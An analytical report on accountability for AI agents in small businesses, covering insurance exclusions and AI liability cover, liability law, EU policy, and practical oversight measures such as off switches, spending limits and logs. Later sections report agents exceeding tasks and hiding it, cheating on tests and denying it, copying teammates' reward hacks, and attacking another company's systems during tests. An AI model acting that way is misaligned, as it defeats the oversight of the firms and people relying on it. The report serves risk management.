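CSIS also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy. It shows cover as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and unavailable for 90. These totals overstate the gap, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk and directors' insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover property damage. The gaps for particular losses are more informative. Cover for injury, property damage and privacy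 breaches was still available, but cover for lost money required a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't have.

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. This can help a customer, but nobody knows whether the insurer will pay until there is a claim. According to CSIS, a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. The case shows how much protection a firm can lose when a court interprets an old policy, although it wasn't about AI.

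### The exclusions of 2026

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, three of which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for "'bodily injury' or 'property damage' arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'" and for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), or CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third, CG 35 08, concerns injury and damage from products and completed work, so it matters more to a firm that builds agents than to one that uses them.

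The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can create "content or responses". An agent that writes to tenants almost certainly fits this definition. If the invented agency were in Denver and its policy contained CG 40 47, its insurer could refuse to pay for the neighbour's ruined belongings. The agency could reply that the damage arose out of a pipe leak the AI did not cause. But American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, and the agent's advice to keep using the bath made the leak worse.

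The insurer W. R. Berkley has a wider exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. CSIS quotes it as excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion extends to a firm's AI procedures and to its failure to spot AI-written content from someone else. Under this wording, a firm could lose its cover because a claimant wrongly blamed AI. A small firm may have no other money to pay the claimant, which gives her lawyer a reason to leave AI out of the claim.

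It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level filings by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. These figures show that insurers may use the exclusions, but not whether they have. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

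Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that without them insurers might refuse some customers altogether. This is a fair point for a letting agency that mainly needs cover for visitors who trip on its stairs. But the agency also has to notice the new exclusion, which may arrive as one extra page at renewal. Its staff can at least search the policy for "artificial intelligence" and ask the broker in writing whether the policy covers what the AI agent does.

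The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, think that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. They may well be right in the long run, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a small firm could suffer an uninsured loss next year.

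ISO's forms are American, but insurers elsewhere often follow its wording. The Australian report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. According to CSIS, Verisk is also working on exclusions specifically for agents.

### New policies for AI agents

Other insurers see an opportunity in these gaps. Cowbell's policy is the closest to what the letting agency would need. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that it will be available from 1 January 2027 and will pay after an "AI Incident". Such incidents include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy can cover the firm's own losses and claims against it.

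The table compares this with other products. It also draws on CSIS, Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* and a January announcement by Armilla AI (2026).

| Insurer or seller | Intended customers | Main cover | Highest limit | Condition or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | Small and medium-sized US firms | Own losses and others' claims | Not stated | Cowbell assesses how the firm monitors and controls its AI |
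| HSB | Small and medium-sized firms | Claims for injury, property damage and advertising injury | Not stated | Only through partner insurers, once regulators approve |
| Armilla AI | Growing AI companies, mid-sized and large firms | Claims over AI errors, including agents' wrong decisions | $25 million | Includes independent certification of the system |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Firms whose agents meet its standard | Losses from AI agents | $50 million | Certification and quarterly tests |
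| AXA XL | Firms that develop or deploy their own generative models | Poisoned training data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act | Not stated | Doesn't cover users of services such as ChatGPT |

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives Cowbell's example of an agent that misreads approvals and pays suppliers twice or for cancelled orders. One supplier then goes into liquidation, so the firm can't get all its money back. The letting agency's £480 payment began in much the same way, but Cowbell covers only money that the firm can't recover, and a solvent plumber could return the £480.

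HSB's policy covers claims that ISO's exclusions remove from general liability insurance. It would help the agency pay for the neighbour's belongings, but the announced cover doesn't include money that an AI agent sends to the wrong person. HSB and Cowbell both call their products AI liability insurance, but only Cowbell's also covers the insured firm's own losses.

Prices are hard to find. AgentInsured, a website with no named author, suggests $15,000 to $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover for a mid-sized company. This is weak evidence, and a firm of 20 people would probably want a lower limit. Cowbell's policy is also "non-admitted", a US term meaning that the state's insurance regulator doesn't approve the wording and the state's guarantee fund generally won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

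#### Why insurers hesitate

An insurer's conditions may be a bigger barrier than the price. Bacudo reports that Cowbell considers how a firm observes its agents, how much authority they have and how it governs their use. The letting agency can't read its agent's log, lets the agent pay bills at night and has named nobody to oversee it. An insurer could reasonably refuse to cover the agency or charge it more. But the director could use the insurer's questions to work out what to fix, and could pass most of them on to the integrator.

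Insurers may not check the answers. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. If AI insurers do the same, injured people may receive compensation, but firms will have little extra reason to be careful.

Insurers also face the risk that many customers' agents will fail at once because they run on the same AI model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a claim in a year. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about 10 claims. But if they all run on one model and a bad update breaks it, the insurer could receive 1,000 claims at once. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000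 losses".

### Who should pay when a small firm can't

If model providers were strictly liable, somebody could usually pay. Providers are much richer than most of their customers and could spread the cost through their prices. They would also have more reason to fix faults that only they can find. But the provider had little influence over the letting agency's duplicate payment, which a better check by the integrator would have stopped. If the provider paid for every mistake, the integrator would have less reason to build that check, and the provider might recover little by suing the integrator.

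Providers' own insurance is limited too. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Some providers can pay far more than insurers will cover, though a smaller one may not be able to. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

Fault-based liability, which most current negligence law uses, rewards each party for taking care. It gives a small firm a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does, as the €500,000 threshold shows. But a victim gets nothing if she can't prove carelessness, or if the careless party has no money. Both are likely with a small integrator that keeps poor records.

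**Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply** is an idea from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the case of the missing €400,000, suppose the integrator could have built the check on new bank details for €300, while the agency would have had to pay someone €3,000 a year to review every transfer. The integrator should then be liable. If the check removed a 2% yearly risk, it would save an integrator with assets of €50,000

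2% × €50,000 = €1,000

a year, so even a firm that could never repay €400,000 would have reason to build it. Yet if it didn't, the agency would still be missing most of its money.

This approach also means that who is liable differs from one accident to the next. The integrator could have fixed the duplicate check at the lowest cost, but only with the bookkeeper's help. A court would have to work out what each party could have done, and at what cost, using records that a small firm may not have. A rule that always makes the same party liable is cruder but much cheaper to apply.

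Compulsory insurance gives more priority to compensation. CSIS notes that Massachusetts required drivers to have liability insurance from 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the Dublin agency would face a premium of €20,000, or €10,000 if it bought the safeguard. If the agent saved only €8,000 a year, the agency would stop using it for messages about gas. That would be a good result, because the agent's expected harm exceeded its value. But the law would be unworkable if insurers refused to sell the cover, and a flat premium would penalise careful firms.

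The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, based on the rules for nuclear power. CSIS objects that the US has about a hundred commercial reactors, all known to one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This objection applies more strongly to insuring every deployer than to insuring the few companies that train the most advanced models. CSIS wants the government to prepare to cover part of the largest losses, after AI companies and insurers have paid their share. That might reassure insurers worried about a faulty update, but a single letting agency's loss would be far too small to trigger it.

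#### Letting a verifier vouch for the agent

Some American states are considering a different arrangement, in which independent experts verify an AI system and its owner gains some protection in court. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows it to license up to five such verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. Courts there will be able to treat a system's verification as evidence. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that the owner of a verified system isn't liable for the risks the verifier checked. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as intentional misconduct or hiding a risk.

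A small firm could choose a verified agent without having to judge the software. But under a rule like Ohio's, the neighbour could lose her claim even if the integrator had been careless, and the integrator would have less reason to keep improving the agent after it passed verification. Connecticut's version avoids most of these problems because a court can still weigh the other evidence. CSIS recommends licensing verifiers, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored CSIS's research.

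### Europe's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept fault-based liability but made causation easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in certain cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

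The proposed directive would have helped the Dublin agency's neighbour only a little. A repairs agent isn't high-risk, so she couldn't have used the special disclosure rule, and she could have relied on the presumption only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. But unlike the Product Liability Directive, it wasn't limited to human victims or a short list of harms, so a company could also have used it if national law allowed a claim for its kind of loss.

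The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal and, according to CSIS, formally withdrew it that July. The subject came up again after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI.

On 22 October 2026, the parties in the European Parliament that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people would hold the manufacturer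 liable.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The interviewer in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has also repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Seeing how one set of rules works before adding another makes some sense, especially for small firms that would have to follow both.

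However, the AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm and punish breaches, and its fines don't go to the person who was hurt. Few of its duties apply to an ordinary repairs agent. The centre-right's argument therefore barely addresses the complaint that victims may go uncompensated.

Van Sparrentak's comparison with an exploding charger is also flawed, because EU law has largely dealt with that kind of harm. The revised Product Liability Directive already covers software that injures people or damages their homes. The case for new rules is stronger for those the directive leaves out, such as Hugging Face and people who lose money or opportunities without any physical damage. Bringing back the 2022 text would help some of them prove their claims, but it wouldn't make AI companies strictly liable, although the comparison implies that it would.

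Opinion does not divide strictly by party either. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Jahangir that the members pointing to gaps in the law included Axel Voss, a centre-right German who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive. For now, national law fills those gaps, so an integrator that sells the same agent in Dublin and Milan can face different claims for the same mistake.

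## Ways to keep someone answerable

Insurance and liability law deal with the cost of an AI agent's mistake after it happens. An organisation can also arrange in advance for someone to notice a mistake, stop the agent and explain what went wrong. Much of the published advice on this assumes the organisation has engineers or a security team. The measures that best suit a small firm rely on what it already has, such as a bank account, a telephone and staff who know the business.

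### What a firm can do by itself

| Measure | What it needs | Failure it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named employee who can stop the agent | An off switch, an hour's training and a deputy | A fault that continues because nobody feels entitled to act | Lost work after false alarms |
| Narrow permissions and spending limits | A list of tasks, and limits that the bank or the software enforces | A single error that the firm can't afford | Staff do the excluded tasks |
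| Logs that the firm holds | A daily copy in the firm's own storage | A dispute in which only the supplier has the evidence | Keeping tenants' data secure |
| A written plan for the first hour | One page, and practice | Delay and confusion after a fault | A few mornings a year |

**A named employee.** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) insists that a human must be accountable for the decision to use an agent and for the access it receives, according to the news site DIGIT. The NCSC also wants agents to have an emergency shutdown, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. The employee doesn't need to understand software, but does need permission to be wrong. Suppose a false alarm costs the invented letting agency £50 in staff time, and a real fault left overnight costs £500. Stopping the agent is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real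 fault is above

£50 / £500 = 10%

An employee who follows this rule could raise several false alarms for every real one, so the director has to agree beforehand not to complain about the false ones.

An agent may run at weekends, when nobody is available to watch it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests refusing an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable. At the agency, weekend payments would wait until Monday. There seems to be no study of whether naming an answerable person reduces losses. The best argument for doing so is the calculation of detection delays, in which much of the damage came from the days between finding a fault and stopping the agent.

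**Permissions and limits.** *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and hid something. The list can't show how common such incidents are, but it is a good reason to prefer limits that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. PocketOS had only written rules, which its agent broke. IMDA likewise recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it.

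IMDA's framework describes Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the approved limits. Terminal 3 sells data-protection technology and gives no figures for errors prevented, so the example shows only that such a limit is possible.

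A small firm can get much of the same protection from a separate bank account with no overdraft. Suppose the letting agency's AI agent makes 30 payments a day averaging £150, or £4,500 in total. If the bookkeeper tops the account up to £5,000 each morning, the agent can't lose more than £5,000 before she next looks at it. Topping it up to £25,000 once a week would save her four transfers and make the largest possible loss five times as big. Neither limit would stop a second payment of £480.

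**Logs.** A log is useful even to a firm that can't interpret it, because an expert can read it later, even if the integrator has gone out of business. IMDA advises organisations to prioritise recording high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to records, and to make sure nobody can delete the evidence of a failure. The letting agency could ask for a nightly spreadsheet listing each payment's time, payee, amount and supporting document, which the bookkeeper could read without help.

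A log that records an agent's reasoning as well as its actions can help people correct its mistakes. In a test by Google and the Singapore government, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered them relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything, so the testers could write a more specific instruction. The record of what an agent did is still stronger evidence than its own explanation of why it did it.

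**The first hour.** The NCSC's advice includes planning for agents' failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The letting agency's plan could fit on one page:

1. Switch the agent off. If the switch fails, cancel its permission at the bank and disconnect it from the inbox.
2. Ring anyone who may be in danger, starting with recent messages about gas, electricity and water.
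3. Ask the bank to stop or recall any wrong payments.
4. Save the log before anyone changes the agent's settings.
5. Tell the director and the integrator, and write down who did what and when.

The plan works only if staff can still arrange repairs themselves. IMDA warns that people may forget how to do a job once agents have taken it over. The agency could switch its agent off for one morning every three months and take repair requests by telephone, which would also show whether the off switch works.

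### Four roles in one small office

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that train general-purpose AI models. Its rules on the most serious risks apply to developers of the most advanced models, not to firms like the letting agency. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four risk roles these developers must assign. The table adds who might fill them at the letting agency.

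| Role | What the holder does | At the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages risk | The director |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to incidents | A property manager, with the off switch |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owner of the risk and watches whether the checks happen | The bookkeeper |
| Assurance | Gives an independent view of whether the arrangements are good enough | The fractional head of technology, if they didn't choose or build the agent |

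If the office manager held all four roles, he would choose the checks, carry them out, confirm that he had done so and decide whether they were adequate. If he stopped opening attachments during a busy month, nobody else would know. A small office can't copy a large company's structure, but it can at least have a second person check how well the first is managing the agent.

For example, the bookkeeper could pick five of the month's payments at random and ring the tenants. If 30% of payments were faulty, she would have an 83% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). If 1% were faulty, her chance would be only about 5%. The sample is therefore a good way to find out whether the daily checks have stopped working, but it will usually miss rare errors.

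Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, recommend another inexpensive tool, the RACI table, which lists who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. If the letting agency had made one for the duplicate check, it would have listed the bookkeeper under "consult", and she would have mentioned the plumber's renumbered reminders.

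### Singapore's division of duties

IMDA's framework is the most detailed official attempt to divide these duties for AI agents. Singapore announced it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA expanded it in May. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

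The framework gives duties to four groups inside an organisation. Leaders set the agent's goals and limits, product teams build and test it, cybersecurity teams protect it, and users follow the rules and report problems. The letting agency has leaders and users but no product or cybersecurity team. Its integrator could do the product team's work, and its managed service provider could do the security work, but only if their contracts include it.

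Under the framework, organisations should settle such duties in their contracts and reconsider the project if gaps remain. If a supplier can't provide proper logs or access controls, the organisation can give the agent less to do. This is useful for a firm with little bargaining power because it doesn't require the supplier's agreement.

Dayos, a software company featured in the framework, decided which tasks to withhold from its agent by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer has to approve the agent's proposals for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The letting agency could sort its own tasks the same way.

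| Agent acts alone, with later checks | Agent prepares, staff approve | Staff only |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming appointments, booking routine repairs, paying small bills | Paying larger bills, using a new contractor | Leaks and gas, refunds, changes to bank details, choosing tenants |

A property manager could draw up this table without knowing anything about software. The middle column has to stay small because the office manager has 20 minutes a day to check bills, and a proper check takes six minutes. The agency should set the approval limit so that only about three bills a day exceed it.

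The evidence for the framework is mainly companies' accounts of their own work. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. Many of the other examples come from much larger organisations, such as the drug company MSD, with 75,000 employees. IMDA also used feedback from more than 60 companies, which suggests the advice is workable but doesn't show that it prevents losses.

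### Guidance and shared expertise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published in May 2026. In a summary reprinted by New Business, the NCSC advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. DIGIT quotes a stricter test from the guidance, that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

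The test refers to an agent's actions, not its code. A stricter reading would rule out most agents in firms without experts. The letting agency's staff can understand a payment or a booking, and can monitor and contain them with a spreadsheet and a bank account with a small balance. They couldn't do the same for changes to the agency's computer settings.

The guidance also asks organisations to consider simpler solutions, including dropping tasks that aren't worth doing. The letting agency could ask its regular plumbers to send one statement a month. The bookkeeper would then pay each plumber once a month, so nobody would need an agent to pay reminders at night.

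There is little official guidance specifically for small firms. In January, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ (2026), and its Australian counterpart published a guide with help from a small-business association, but it covers applications such as ChatGPT and Copilot rather than agents. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) covers agents in small and medium-sized businesses, but it isn't official. In August the NCSC was still working on formal guidance about agents.

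Trade and professional bodies can pass such advice on. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* explains to chartered accountants what the NCSC advises, and they could then tell small firms that ask them about technology.

A trade body could also employ an expert tester for its members to share. If 300 letting agencies each paid £200 a year, they would raise £60,000, roughly enough for one tester. The tester could also collect fault reports. If a fault affected each agency once every five years on average, a single agency would probably put it down to bad luck, but the trade body would hear of about 60 cases a year. This would work only if members were willing to admit mistakes to a body that their competitors also belong to, and it would work best if they used similar agents. It is still a proposal, with no results yet.

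Some tests are easy to copy. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Knovel logged in as staff with restricted access and asked indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's revenue. It then compared the answers with those authorised staff received. An employee of the letting agency could run a similar test by writing to the agent as a tenant and asking for the upstairs neighbour's telephone number.

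### Certificates and test scores

A certificate lets a buyer rely on someone else's examination of a product or company, but only for what that examination covered. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified integrator could still sell an agent with a weak duplicate check. A certificate for the agent itself would be more relevant, but it may no longer apply after the model or settings change. It could also cost too much for a two-person integrator with a few customers. Connecticut's pilot of licensed verifiers doesn't start until July 2027, so it can't yet show whether verified agents cause fewer losses.

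Public test results cost the buyer nothing. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat by taking shortcuts that appear to complete a task but break a rule or defeat the task's purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it.

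The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given the margin of error, the rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer could therefore use the scores to avoid the worst models, but not to choose between two that are a few points apart.

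Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. But it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives a letting agency a reason to care whether a model cheats in tests, even if the agency sees little connection to booking plumbers. Faisal cites some support from Anthropic research, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

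The score still leaves out much of what the agency needs to know. It measures cheating, and the agent that paid the plumber twice hadn't cheated, since it ran its check and the check found nothing. Gray Swan tested models in its own scenarios, not the integrator's agent with the agency's instructions and bank access. The score also can't predict how many of the agency's 30 daily payments will go wrong, because many of them give the agent no opportunity to cheat.

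A model that does well at avoiding cheating may do less well on other risks. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions that attackers place in emails or web pages. This resistance matters to an agency whose agent reads messages from strangers.

Buying the most advanced model isn't a reliable substitute for checking the score. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, CyberScoop reports. All five models cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor check.

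### When agents hand work to other agents

A test of one agent can also be a poor guide to how several behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six advanced models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Anyone who runs several agents should therefore remove bad examples from the shared record as well as correct them.

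Responsibility is harder to trace when the agents come from different companies. Suppose the letting agency's agent asks another company's agent to find an electrician, and that agent gets prices from a third. If the electrician never arrives, the letting agency may not know that the other two agents exist.

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan proposes three legal requirements for such systems:

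- a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions and output, and who developed it
- a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer
- rules for dividing liability between developers whose agents worked together without a human choosing the combination

The logs would help a court find out where the electrician's booking disappeared, though not necessarily why. They need common standards and probably a law, because a letting agency can't make distant companies keep records. They would also add work for small integrators and create more copies of tenants' data. Srinivasan bases the case for them on experience with other connected systems, such as automated trading, not on a trial with AI agents.

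One of Srinivasan's options for dividing liability is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The letting agency would then know which company to claim from, but that company could be its two-person integrator, which may be unable to pay. For now, the agency can forbid its agent to pass work to outside agents. MSD has a similar rule that, by default, confines agents in other companies' software to that software.

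### What could still go wrong at the letting agency

Suppose the invented letting agency adopts the strongest of these measures. It names a property manager to run the agent, limits the bank account to £5,000, keeps its own log, reserves the riskiest tasks for staff and practises its plan. If the daily checks take half an hour on 240 working days, at £20 an hour, they cost

0.5 × 240 × £20 = £2,400 a year

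plus whatever the integrator charges for the changes. The smallest package from one British seller of fractional AI officers costs £48,000.

| Mishap | Most useful measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber receives £480 twice | One monthly statement, paid by the bookkeeper | The bookkeeper makes a mistake |
| The agency pays £960 for a pump that nobody fitted | Staff approve larger bills and ring the tenant | The bill is just below the limit for approval |
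| The agent says a leak can wait | Every message about water goes to someone on call | A tenant writes only that "the floor feels soft" |
| The agent promises a £450 refund | A notice that only staff can agree refunds | A tenant relies on the promise without seeing the notice |
| A fraudster receives €400,000 in rent | Staff pay the rent and ring clients about new bank details | The fraudster deceives an employee |
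| The agent stops offering an electrician work | A monthly look at who gets the jobs | He loses several weeks' income first |

The bank account puts a firm limit on what the agent can pay out, but there is no such limit on the harm from a bad answer. A misjudged message about gas could kill someone, so the agency still needs insurance. Letting agencies already faced several of the remaining risks before they used AI.

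### Does naming someone only create a scapegoat?

One objection to naming a property manager as the person answerable for the agent is that she isn't really in charge of it if she can't inspect it. Naming her could let the director and the integrator blame her for failures she had little control over, which would make her what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". Her colleagues might also stop looking for mistakes because they see the agent as her job.

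This fairly describes a firm that gives someone a title and nothing else. Mo and colleagues, like Reed and colleagues, link responsibility to both control and knowledge. Without a switch, a log or time to read it, the property manager would have little control or knowledge. Naming her could be worse than naming nobody, because it would hide the gap from customers and insurers.

The remedy is to match what she answers for to what she can do. It would be fair to make her explain why she didn't stop the agent after three complaints, but not why the model misread an invoice. The integrator should explain how the check worked, and the director should explain the decision to let the agent handle money. The EU's code applies the same principle to model providers, which must give the people in the four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. These companies must also protect whistleblowers,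 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Leaving the role empty wouldn't protect staff from blame either. Nobody had put the office manager in charge of the agent, but his name was on the £960 payment. A property manager offered a written role can at least refuse it until she has the switch, the log and half an hour a day. If the director won't provide them, she should ask for the refusal in writing.
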